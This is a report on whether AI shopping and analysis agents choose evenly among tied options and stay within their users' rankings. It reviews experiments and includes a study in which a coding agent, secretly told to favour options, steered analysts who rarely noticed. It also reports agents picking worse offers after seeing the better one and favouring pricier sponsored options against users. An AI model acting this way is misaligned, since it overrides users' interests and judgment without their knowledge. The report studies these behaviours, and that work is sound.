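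The office owner could adopt a similar rule and stay with her current supplier whenever offers tie. But a fixed rule still favors some sellers, though openly, and under this one a new supplier would lose every tie. Sellers can also adapt to a rule once they know it. If alphabetical order settled ties, a seller could rename itself "AAA Paper" to win them.

For groups, a fixed rule often can't treat all voters and all options alike. Suppose partner 1 prefers office a, partner 2 prefers office b, and their rule picks a. If they swap preferences, a rule that treats the offices alike must pick b, because the offices have exchanged places. But a rule that treats the partners alike must still pick a, because one partner still prefers each office. So no fixed rule can treat both the partners and the offices alike in this case, but a coin toss can.

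Bubboloni and Gori (2019), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, give the general condition for rules that rank all the options. A fixed rule can treat all voters equally and all options equally only if the number of voters is not divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of options. Five partners could have such a rule for ranking three offices, but four partners could not, because 4 is divisible by 2. Ranking the options in advance favors some of them, and naming one member as tie-breaker gives that person extra influence.

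The tie rule can matter even if a tie never happens. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) point out in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* that strategic voters consider only the cases in which their own vote would change the result. In those cases their vote makes or breaks a tie, so the tie rule determines how they vote.

For example, suppose x and y have five votes each, z has four, and one voter remains. She values a win for z at 10, for x at 4 and for y at 0. If she votes for z, all three tie. If a lot settles the tie, voting for z is worth 14/3, or about 4.7, to her on average, which is more than the 4 she gets by voting for x. But if the rule gives ties to y, she should vote for x.

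Some fixed rules also produce strange winners. Freeman and colleagues discuss a common single transferable vote rule that eliminates all candidates tied for last place. In their example, three voters put c first, two put a first and b second, and two put b first and a second. The rule eliminates both a and b, so c wins, although either would have beaten c by 4–3. If each group were 1,000 times larger, one voter changing their first choice could break the tie and make c lose by about 1,000 votes.

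### Giving everyone a chance

Another argument for lots is that they are fairer to the people who want what the principal is giving out. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their version on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim, while a draw gives both a chance. Broome thinks someone with a slightly weaker claim should also get a chance, though a smaller one, so he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

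A weighted lottery can produce a very bad result when claims are very unequal. Jain and colleagues adapt an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker that such a lottery could give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival over one with a 99% chance. They therefore also consider giving part of the supply to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cutoff.

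They tested this on Swiss unemployment data. A model predicted who would stay out of work for at least a year, and there was enough help for a quarter of the people. Half of the help went to those with the highest predicted risk, and a lottery distributed the rest among people on either side of the cutoff. The share of help that reached people who did stay unemployed for a year fell by 0.8%. This small drop suggests that the model could barely distinguish the people near the cutoff, so they were close to a real tie.

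Lots may help more when many institutions use similar software, because the same people could otherwise lose everywhere. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, Jain and colleagues found that the share of people rejected everywhere could fall by more than 20% if decision-makers gave up 2% of the expected benefit. They don't recommend lotteries in areas such as criminal justice, where courts should judge each defendant separately rather than compare defendants' claims.

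Ben and Cal, who both want the middle desk, have a stronger case for a draw than two paper sellers do, because a seller probably has no claim to anyone's order. But separate draws at each office would still stop a popular assistant from sending every tied order to one seller. If 10,000 offices each drew between sellers A and B, each seller would get about 5,000 orders, whereas a single shared draw would give all 10,000 to one of them.

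### What a draw can cost

Drawing lots can do harm when several choices depend on each other, as in school admissions. Suppose three schools have one place each, and three pupils rank the schools as follows.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Birch | Ashdown | Cedar |
| Emil | Cedar | Birch | Ashdown |
| Faye | Birch | Cedar | Ashdown |

Birch gives priority to Emil, who lives nearby, and ranks Dina and Faye equal. Cedar puts Faye above Emil. Pupils apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. Those turned away apply to their next choice, and a school may drop its current pupil if someone with higher priority applies.

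Suppose Birch tosses a coin between Dina and Faye. If Faye wins, she stays at Birch, Emil stays at Cedar, and Dina goes to Ashdown. If Dina wins, this happens:

1. Faye applies to Cedar and displaces Emil.
2. Emil applies to Birch and displaces Dina.
3. Dina goes to Ashdown.

Dina ends up at Ashdown whether she wins or loses the coin toss. But when she wins, Emil and Faye both get their second choices and would rather swap. The toss therefore leaves two pupils worse off half the time and never helps anyone.

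The office owner could have a similar problem if she ranked two printers equal and two brands of toner equal, but each brand fitted only one printer. Separate draws would give her the wrong toner half the time. She should instead make a single draw between matching pairs of printer and toner.

A draw also wastes anything useful that the assistant knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models this trade-off for an AI that may be entirely on its user's side or entirely against her. In one of the paper's examples, scaled up to 900 patients, a treatment would help 400 and harm 500. The doctor can't tell which patients it would help, but the AI may be able to. Each treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms.

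If the doctor lets the AI choose 400 patients, the result is +400 at best and −400 at worst. If she treats nobody, the result is 0 regardless of the AI's goals. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to use the AI, the average result is +200 at best and −200 at worst. The coin toss reduces the AI's power to help and its power to harm equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unrestricted, the doctor can't gain more than one unit of benefit for each unit of risk.

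She can do better by limiting what the AI knows. Suppose she gives it only information that can't identify any group in which the treatment helps fewer than a third of the patients, and lets it choose 150 people. At best, the treatment helps all 150, a result of +150. At worst, it helps 50 and harms 100, a result of −50. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

This is a problem for supporters of drawing lots, because in the model, the case for using the AI is strongest when the treatment is about as likely to help as to harm, which is when the doctor is almost indifferent between treating and not treating. At exactly 50–50, some limited use of the AI is better than ignoring it, unless the doctor cares only about the worst case. A tie alone is therefore not a reason to draw lots instead of using an informed assistant.

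But the doctor has to know in advance how much the information could reveal, and Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data. An owner who can't tell which facts about sellers a hostile assistant could exploit may find it much easier to draw lots.

### When the tie is a mistake

A fair draw doesn't help if the options weren't tied. In November 2026, Mayor Robert Nelson of Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, and challenger Halyn Roth each received 1,401 votes. Minnesota law requires officials to settle such ties by lot. In 2014, The Washington Post counted 35 states that used some form of lot for tied elections (cited in Sanders, 2026, *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag*).

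Nelson won the draw, but Roth asked for a recount and challenged a ballot. The city's canvassing board, which certifies the results, upheld the challenge (MPR News, *Spring Lake Park mayor files court challenge against ballot decision*, 2026). The board was made up of the city council, and most members voted against the city administrator's recommendation (MPR News, *Spring Lake Park Mayor decision could be taken to court*, 2026). The decision tipped the election to Roth. Nelson went to court, but a judge dismissed the case in December (MPR News, *Judge dismisses legal challenge in Spring Lake Park mayor election*, 2026).

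Sanders recounts that in a 2017 Virginia race, the Republican David Yancey successfully challenged one ballot, which created a tie with the Democrat Simonds. Yancey then won the draw, and the Republicans kept control of the state's House of Delegates.

The same problem arises with the owner's toner cartridges. If she ranks the 1,000-page cartridge equal to the 2,000-page one because she hasn't read the small print, a draw gives her the worse cartridge half the time. A draw also can't restore an offer that the assistant left off the list. And if Chang is right about parity, tossing a coin to choose between the two pictures for the waiting room needs an outside justification, such as saving time.

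### Who draws, from what list and with what record

The assistant shouldn't make the draw itself, because a language model asked to pick at random may still favor some options. An ordinary random number generator is enough. Blankenstein and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for tool choice, in which software filters out unsuitable tools and then draws from the rest. The assistant also must not be able to repeat the draw. If it could secretly redraw up to twice whenever seller B won, seller A would win 87.5% of the time.

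The owner should fix the list before the draw and give each seller one entry. If seller A listed its offer once and seller B listed its offer nine times, B would win 90% of the draws. She should also remove any offer whose worst plausible outcome she couldn't accept, because a draw makes that outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A fixed rule is easy to check afterwards because anyone can apply it again. A single random draw is harder to check because a fair draw and a rigged one can both produce seller A. The owner therefore needs a record of the list, the random number and the result, which would also help her detect bias over many purchases. One line in the order log is enough for a carton of paper, but for an expensive contract she could number the offers in public and use the next state lottery result to choose one.

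## Do AI agents choose evenly among equal options, and only among equals?

The owner needs a random draw less if her assistant already chooses evenly when offers tie. She has a bigger problem if it sometimes buys offers she ranks lower, because the case for tie-breaking assumes that it never does. Researchers have tested both behaviors, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025. The agents often strongly favored one of several equal options. They also sometimes chose worse options, but usually less often when the user had clearly stated what mattered.

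### Five services that do the same job

Blankenstein and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models choose evenly. For each of their ten groups of five online services, they prepared 100 requests that any of the five could handle. They gave each request to each of seven models five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. Each model made 500 choices per group.

The researchers measured how far these choices were from an even split, using what statisticians call the total variation distance. If a group has K services and the model picks service i in a share Pᵢ of its choices, the distance is

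½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

Suppose a model picks one weather service 60% of the time and each of four others 10% of the time. An even split would give each service 20%, so the first is 40 points too high and the other four are each 10 points too low. These differences add up to 80 points. Half of that is 40 points, or 0.40, which means 40% of the calls would have to move to other services to make the split even.

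With five services, the distance is 0 for an even split and 0.80 for a model that always picks the same one. A model that picked at random would still score about 0.04 over 500 choices, because chance rarely produces an exactly even split.

Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the distance once for the services and once for positions on the list, then averaged the two. A model that always called the same service, or always called the first one listed, would average 0.40. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.38.

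| Model | Lean toward particular services | Lean toward places on the list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The models relied more on list order when no service stood out. Software can shuffle the list each time so that its order favors no service, but the models would still lean toward particular services. If the favorite in the weather example had a hidden fault, the fault would affect 60% of the user's requests, compared with 20% under a uniform draw.

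Five of the models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were newer than GPT-3.5, tended to favor the same services. Using models from several companies would therefore even out the choices less than one might hope.

The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the wording of the request. For Gemini, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group moved about a third of the calls. Choosing by description is not unreasonable, since the description is often the only evidence a model has about what a service does. But all five services could do the job, so choosing this way favors the provider whose wording happens to fit. The features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service. Models still favored some services even when the researchers scrambled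 nearly all the text describing them.

Allouah and colleagues found that sellers could exploit this. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category of their mock store and told it not to invent features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference. But a new title raised one mouse pad's share of purchases by almost 22 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was also the buyer, and by about 5 points when Claude Sonnet 4 was.

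Training can also shift a model's choices. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3 8B, extra training on detailed text about one language-identification service. The share of the time the model chose that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. An even share would be 20%, so the training reduced a bias against the service but didn't create one in its favor. The result suggests that a provider could win business from AI agents by getting more text about its service into their training data.

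GPT-4.1 mini chose much more evenly with the researchers' remedy, in which a second model filters out unsuitable tools and software draws from the rest. The filter almost never let an unsuitable tool through, but it wrongly removed about 11% of the suitable ones. For 137 of the 300 requests that exactly two tools could handle, it kept only one of the two, which in effect broke the tie before the draw. The office owner avoids this problem if she decides for herself which offers are tied.

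Coding agents may have similar biases. Blankenstein and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Xiaoyu Zhang and others that found language models favor certain providers when they write code. But an agent that keeps choosing the same library may have a good reason, since few libraries are equally good. To test for bias, researchers could tell the agent that the developer likes two libraries equally and see whether it still favors one.

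### First on the list or first to reply

Some agents choose evenly in some settings. In one experiment in *Magentic Marketplace*, agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor and found three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first, second and third on the list about equally often. Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, chose the third restaurant 57% of the time and the third contractor 67%.

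Two of the models that chose evenly there clearly favored some positions in the mock store. Allouah and colleagues estimated how often each model would choose each position on a page with two rows of four identical products, where an even split would be 12.5% each. By their estimates, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom right product only 4.5% of the time, but at least five times as often if that product were moved to the middle of the top row.

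On the total variation scale, these estimates are about 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.26 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose nearly evenly in the other experiment, so the lean seems to depend on the task and layout as well as the model. An owner therefore can't assume that an assistant that chose evenly in someone else's test will do the same with her offers.

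Telling the agents to ignore position helped only a little. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the top row about 3.5 times as often as an identical one directly below it, and the instruction reduced this to about 2.8 times. For GPT-4.1, the figure fell from 2.9 to 2.7. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data.

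Letting a model reason longer may help more. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. A product's position in the list affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. Some models tended to neglect products in the middle, but all of them did so less at higher effort.

The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* favored the business that replied first much more strongly. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, and even then it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

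An agent that pays before the other proposals arrive has nothing to compare, so it isn't breaking a tie and may accept a worse offer just as readily. When the researchers had agents start with 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit, measured as the value of what they got minus what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the habit of accepting early proposals was partly responsible. An owner can remove the advantage of replying first by collecting all the offers before the assistant chooses, but this doesn't remove the advantage of being first on her list.

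### What a lean is worth in money

An uneven split doesn't measure how strong a lean is. Suppose assistant X always buys from seller A when sellers A and B both charge $40, but switches to B if A charges $40.50. Assistant Y also always buys from A at equal prices, but switches only when A charges $48. Both have the largest possible lean on the total variation scale, but Y's could cost the owner far more if it overrode her ranking.

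Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this difference. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one description. They swapped which product had the sentence and which came first, so that neither the product nor its position could explain the result. Then they raised the price of the product with the sentence until the agent chose it only half the time.

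The extra price at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. Let S(g) be the share of choices that go to the favored product when it costs a fraction g more than the other. The price-equivalent is then the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

The full audit covered 113,472 trials with seven language models, and Buecheler and colleagues ran the complete set of sentences on GPT-4o. With six kinds of added wording, GPT-4o chose the favored product at least 95% of the time at equal prices. An ordinary test at equal prices would barely distinguish the six, but their effects differed widely when measured as price differences. The weakest, a sentence about low stock, was equivalent to a price difference of 1.6%, or 64 cents on a $40 carton of paper. The strongest, a claim to be the best-selling model, "chosen by over 100,000 customers," was equivalent to 21.4%, or $8.56.

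Not all of this is a bias between equal options. If a product really has 100,000 buyers, that may be some evidence of its quality, and a sensible shopper might pay a little more for it. Another comparison avoids this problem because both descriptions gave the same fact. One product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." GPT-4o chose the first product 72% of the time at equal prices, and still chose it half the time when it cost about 22% more, which is almost $9 on a $40 product.

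Other models reacted differently to the same pair of sentences. The price-equivalent was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and zero for Llama 3.3 70B, a model with freely available weights. It was more than 110% for Amazon's Nova Micro, but price had little effect on that model's choices in general. A price-equivalent depends on how strongly both the wording and the price affect an agent's choices, so it doesn't measure either effect alone.

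The method can also measure the value of list position as a percentage of price, and the results seem to conflict. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models whose choices depended strongly on price, and 14% for GPT-4o mini. In the mock store, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 113% for Claude Sonnet 4.

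The mock store showed eight products with different brands, ratings and numbers of reviews, so price was only one of many considerations, whereas Buecheler and colleagues matched two products in everything except price. The owner's tied offers of paper are more like the matched pair, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide for her. But even these are rough, because the study used only six pairs of products in each of two categories. For one of the stronger sales claims, the estimates for individual pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%.

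### Missing the better offer

The simplest test of whether an agent chooses only among equals is to offer it two identical products at different prices. Buecheler and colleagues did this as a check on their main experiment, pricing one product 10% higher than the other. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet chose the more expensive one about 1% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B almost never did. Claude Haiku chose it 18% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35%, and Nova Micro 44%, which is close to the 50% expected from random choice.

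Allouah and colleagues used eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The table gives the share of trials in which each model failed to choose the better listing.

| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
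| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models generally did better, but not in every test. When all eight listings had slightly different prices, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheapest one 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 missed it 13% of the time.

Missing a 1% discount costs little. If the owner makes 200 purchases of $50 each, GPT-4.1's error rate would cost her $9.30 on average, within the $100 limit for near-ties of 1%. But if Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 10% discount on a third of those purchases, she would lose more than $300. The limit doesn't cover that loss, because she would never have marked offers $5 apart as equal.

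When the agents made mistakes, their explanations showed that in some trials they had noticed no difference and treated all eight products as identical. In others, they identified the better product but chose another one. Sometimes they gave no reason for this, and sometimes they gave one, such as a preference for the "standard" price or a suspicion that the lower price was a display error.

In the first kind of mistake, the agent sees a tie that doesn't exist, and reading the page more accurately should prevent this. The others are more worrying for the owner, because the agent has seen that one offer is better on price or rating and still takes a worse one. But the agent's explanations may not reveal what caused a choice, since a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in it.

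### When the user states what matters

In most of these tests, nobody had given the agents a ranking, so the failures don't show that agents ignore one. The mock store's standard prompt left the choice to the agent's judgment, and Buecheler and colleagues asked the agent only which product it would recommend to a customer.

Agents did much better with an explicit requirement. When Allouah and colleagues specified a brand, color or maximum price, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes only on color, about 4% of the time. General preferences also had a strong effect. A 10% price cut normally raised a product's odds of being chosen by about 20%. When the prompt added that the user was price sensitive and that position should not matter, the same cut raised the odds by 81% to 165%, depending on the model.

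The MIT Media Lab reports a similar pattern from more than 80,000 experiments with 17 shopping agents. The agents treated user preferences, such as a tight budget, almost like hard rules. Otherwise, product order, ratings, prices and small nudges largely determined what they chose, and people were far less sensitive to these signals. At an earlier stage of shopping, however, Wadi and Ma found that a product's rank had less effect on whether an agent inspected it than on whether a person did. An agent may therefore look through more of the list than a person would and still be easier to sway when it chooses.

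Clear instructions also help when information is hard to get. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another experiment by Wadi and Ma, in which eight language models shopping for coffee had to request each product detail separately. The table shows how often they chose the coffee with the lowest price by weight.

| Instruction | Inspection free | Each inspection costs $10 |
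|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Goal specifies lowest price by weight | 94% | 83% |

With the vague goal and the fee, the models often didn't ask for the weight of the package. This may be reasonable, since a person who had to pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee might do without it. But an agent that hasn't looked up the weight can't know whether two bags are equally good value. It could treat a large bag and a small bag at the same price as tied, much as the owner did with the two toner cartridges. Real assistants don't pay $10 per inspection, but looking things up takes time and computing power, so the owner should state which details an assistant must check.

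An explicit instruction may offer less protection if the agent also serves someone else. *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, describes a Princeton and University of Washington study of flight-booking agents in situations where the user's interests conflict with the platform's. Of 23 models, 15 favored a more expensive sponsored option in more than half of cases.

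The word "sponsored" probably doesn't explain this by itself, since in the mock store it lowered a product's 10% chance of being chosen to between 8% and 9%. The conflict of interest seems a likelier cause. An agent with such a conflict could follow the owner's ranking when she compares prices herself but depart from it when the platform earns more from another choice. A test without a conflict of interest wouldn't detect this.

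### What a test of current models would have to show

Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or 2025, including GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). By December 2026, newer models had overtaken all three. Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer discounts than Claude Sonnet 3.5, which suggests that current models would make fewer obvious mistakes. It is less clear that they would choose more evenly, because an agent can strongly favor one of several equal offers without making any mistake that its developers would want to correct.

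None of these experiments gave an agent a ranking with marked ties and told it to choose only from the top level. A direct test would do this, for example with two offers ranked equal and a third just below them. Researchers would swap the offers' names, descriptions and positions between trials to find out what the agent was responding to. *Toolflation* (2026), an experiment with a simulated market for AI tools, uses part of this design. The buyer agents see each tool under a random code name and in a new random order for every question, and they know that all the tools cost the same.

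An agent would count as choosing evenly only if its total variation distance were close to that of a random number generator making the same number of choices. It would count as staying within ties only if it rejected the third offer even when that offer came first or had the most appealing description. The test should include small price differences, costly information and a platform with its own interests, because earlier agents did badly under these conditions.

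Allouah and colleagues ran about 100 trials for each kind of explicit requirement. An agent that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 trials without a mistake to be confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Either rate may be good enough for someone who buys paper once a month, but a company that makes 200,000 purchases a year could expect up to 6,000 mistakes at 3% and up to 200 at 0.1%.

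Researchers would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favored the bottom row of the page, but the release chose products in the top row about 1.8 times as often as identical ones below. The office lamp and toilet paper chosen most often also changed, although the products on offer were the same. An assistant could therefore pass the test one month and develop a new bias the next, even if its owner changed nothing.

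## Do people keep their own judgment when an AI leans one way?

Even an assistant that followed its owner's ranking perfectly would protect her only if the ranking were her own. The zero-loss proof assumes that her preferences are fixed before the assistant acts. If the assistant can influence which offers she ranks equal, or which of two equal offers she later prefers, its power goes beyond breaking ties. Researchers have found this kind of influence among data analysts, essay writers and people judging faces, and many participants didn't realize how much the AI had affected them.

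### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports the experiment closest to the owner's situation. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates causes and effects, to analyze data with Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic makes the agent and published the study.

Each analyst had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised the productivity of farms in a fictional cooperative. The board would expand the service if the gain was about 3% to 4% and otherwise end it, but it hadn't defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions, each with two options that a competent person could defend (listed in Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

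| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Comparison | How much enrolled farms changed over time, compared with the others | How enrolled farms differ from the others, after statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

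For each decision, a coin flip secretly set which option the agent favored. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this option as its own view, bring it up at the right moment and make the best case the data allowed. It could not lie, invent data or hide unfavorable results, and it could change its view if the evidence clearly supported the other option. A fifth coin flip set whether it favored expanding or ending the service.

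Across four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, its coin flips would have matched their choices about half the time. The share ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, but in some of these they would have chosen it anyway. Suppose the analyst follows the agent whichever way it leans in a share f of decisions and ignores it in the rest. Her choice still matches the coin in half of the rest, so the total share of matches is f + ½(1 − f). Setting this equal to 86% gives f = 72%.

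Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent favored it and when the agent favored the alternative. It was one of four effects they had registered for testing.

| Effect of the agent's lean on | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | +72 | 60 to 83 | below 0.001 |
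| The final recommendation | +17 | includes zero | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | includes zero | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 | excludes zero | below 0.001 |

The two middle results are compatible with no effect, but they are not good evidence that there was none. Each analyst made only one final recommendation, and a simple comparison of two groups of 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 40 points.

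The last estimate comes from only 38 cases, in which an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent built the model, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

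The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. That is a weakness, but it is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points. The study's narrow setting is a bigger limitation, because it used one task with artificial data and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. They might have held firmer views about a subject they worked on every day.

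### How four defensible choices can settle a conclusion

Each of the four decisions could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Suppose the estimate is 0% if an analyst takes the less favorable option every time, and each more favorable option adds 2 points. Of the 16 possible combinations, 11 include at least two of the more favorable options, so they give an estimate of 4% or more and support expanding the service. The other 5 give 2% or less and support ending it.

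An agent that always argued for the favorable option could lead the analyst to an estimate of 8%, while one that always argued for the other option could lead her to 0%. In either case, she would have made four reasonable choices, and someone who checked her work would find no mistakes.

The study's results fit this explanation. The agent's four leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The analysis was exploratory and used at most 50 recommendations, so the 82% figure could be lower in a new sample.

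The agent's view on the recommendation seems to have mattered less. About 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favored it, and 36% did when the agent opposed it. The researchers think the threshold largely determined the recommendation once an analyst had an estimate. If so, a rule that the agent may advise on methods but not on the final recommendation would do little to protect the board, because the agent could still influence the result through its advice on methods, without saying anything false.

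The problem also occurs with real data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyze the same data in four high-stakes domains. The agents reported different and often opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. In an earlier study, 42 teams of human researchers analyzed one immigration dataset, and their estimates differed according to their ideology. The AI agents reproduced 72% of that ideological gap.

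An analyst might rank yield per hectare and yield per dollar equally and let the agent pick. But the choice could determine whether the estimate is 2% or 4%, and that difference may matter a great deal to the board she works for. She can check whether it does by having the agent run all 16 combinations. If every estimate is above 4%, the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. If some are below 3%, the board should see the range and decide which measure it wants.

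### Whose judgment was it?

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked why they had chosen one option over the other, 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions gave their recommendation an average confidence of 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for the rest.

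This doesn't prove that the analysts gave up their judgment. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. If you have no view about two defensible methods and a capable colleague gives you a good reason for one, it is sensible to take the advice. You may also come to agree with the reason, and then repeating it is honest.

But a good reason for one option doesn't show how it compares with the other. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative. In 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about other options. If the coin flip had gone the other way, most of the analysts would have accepted the opposite conclusion just as readily. The board would therefore be wrong to treat an analyst's signature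 as evidence that she had weighed both options independently.

The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent in other respects. Three of the 50 who used it made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with six of another 11 professionals who did the task without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without AI. Those 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, people who trust an agent because it often prevents mistakes may extend that trust to choices where neither option is a mistake.

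Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), another Chinese report. With 50 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Qianou Ma and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. In it, 20 professionals used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less of the test, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people find errors, and the four farm decisions contained none.

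People can influence one another similarly without any AI. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses. Those prices affected experienced real estate agents as strongly as they affected students, though the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. The trial of the 50 analysts can't show that an AI is more persuasive than a person, because it compared an AI leaning one way with an AI leaning the other way, not with a human colleague making the same arguments.

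A more serious doubt is whether ordinary agents behave like the one in the trial, which the researchers had told to take sides. When they ran the agent without these instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent can have a consistent lean of its own. But it may argue for that lean less forcefully, or explain both options more often, and then fewer people would follow it.

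The researchers suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because many of the analysts who had already stated a preference changed it when the agent disagreed.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

An AI can influence people without having a conversation with them. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on writing short essays while software suggests how to continue the sentences. It builds on a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on writing with an opinionated assistant. Science Advances published the final version in March 2026.

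In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some had no help, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterward, everyone answered a survey about their own views.

People who had the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, a little less than an eighth of the possible range (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). They also shifted more than people who had read the list, so new information can't fully explain the effect. Something about receiving the suggestions while writing seems to add to it.

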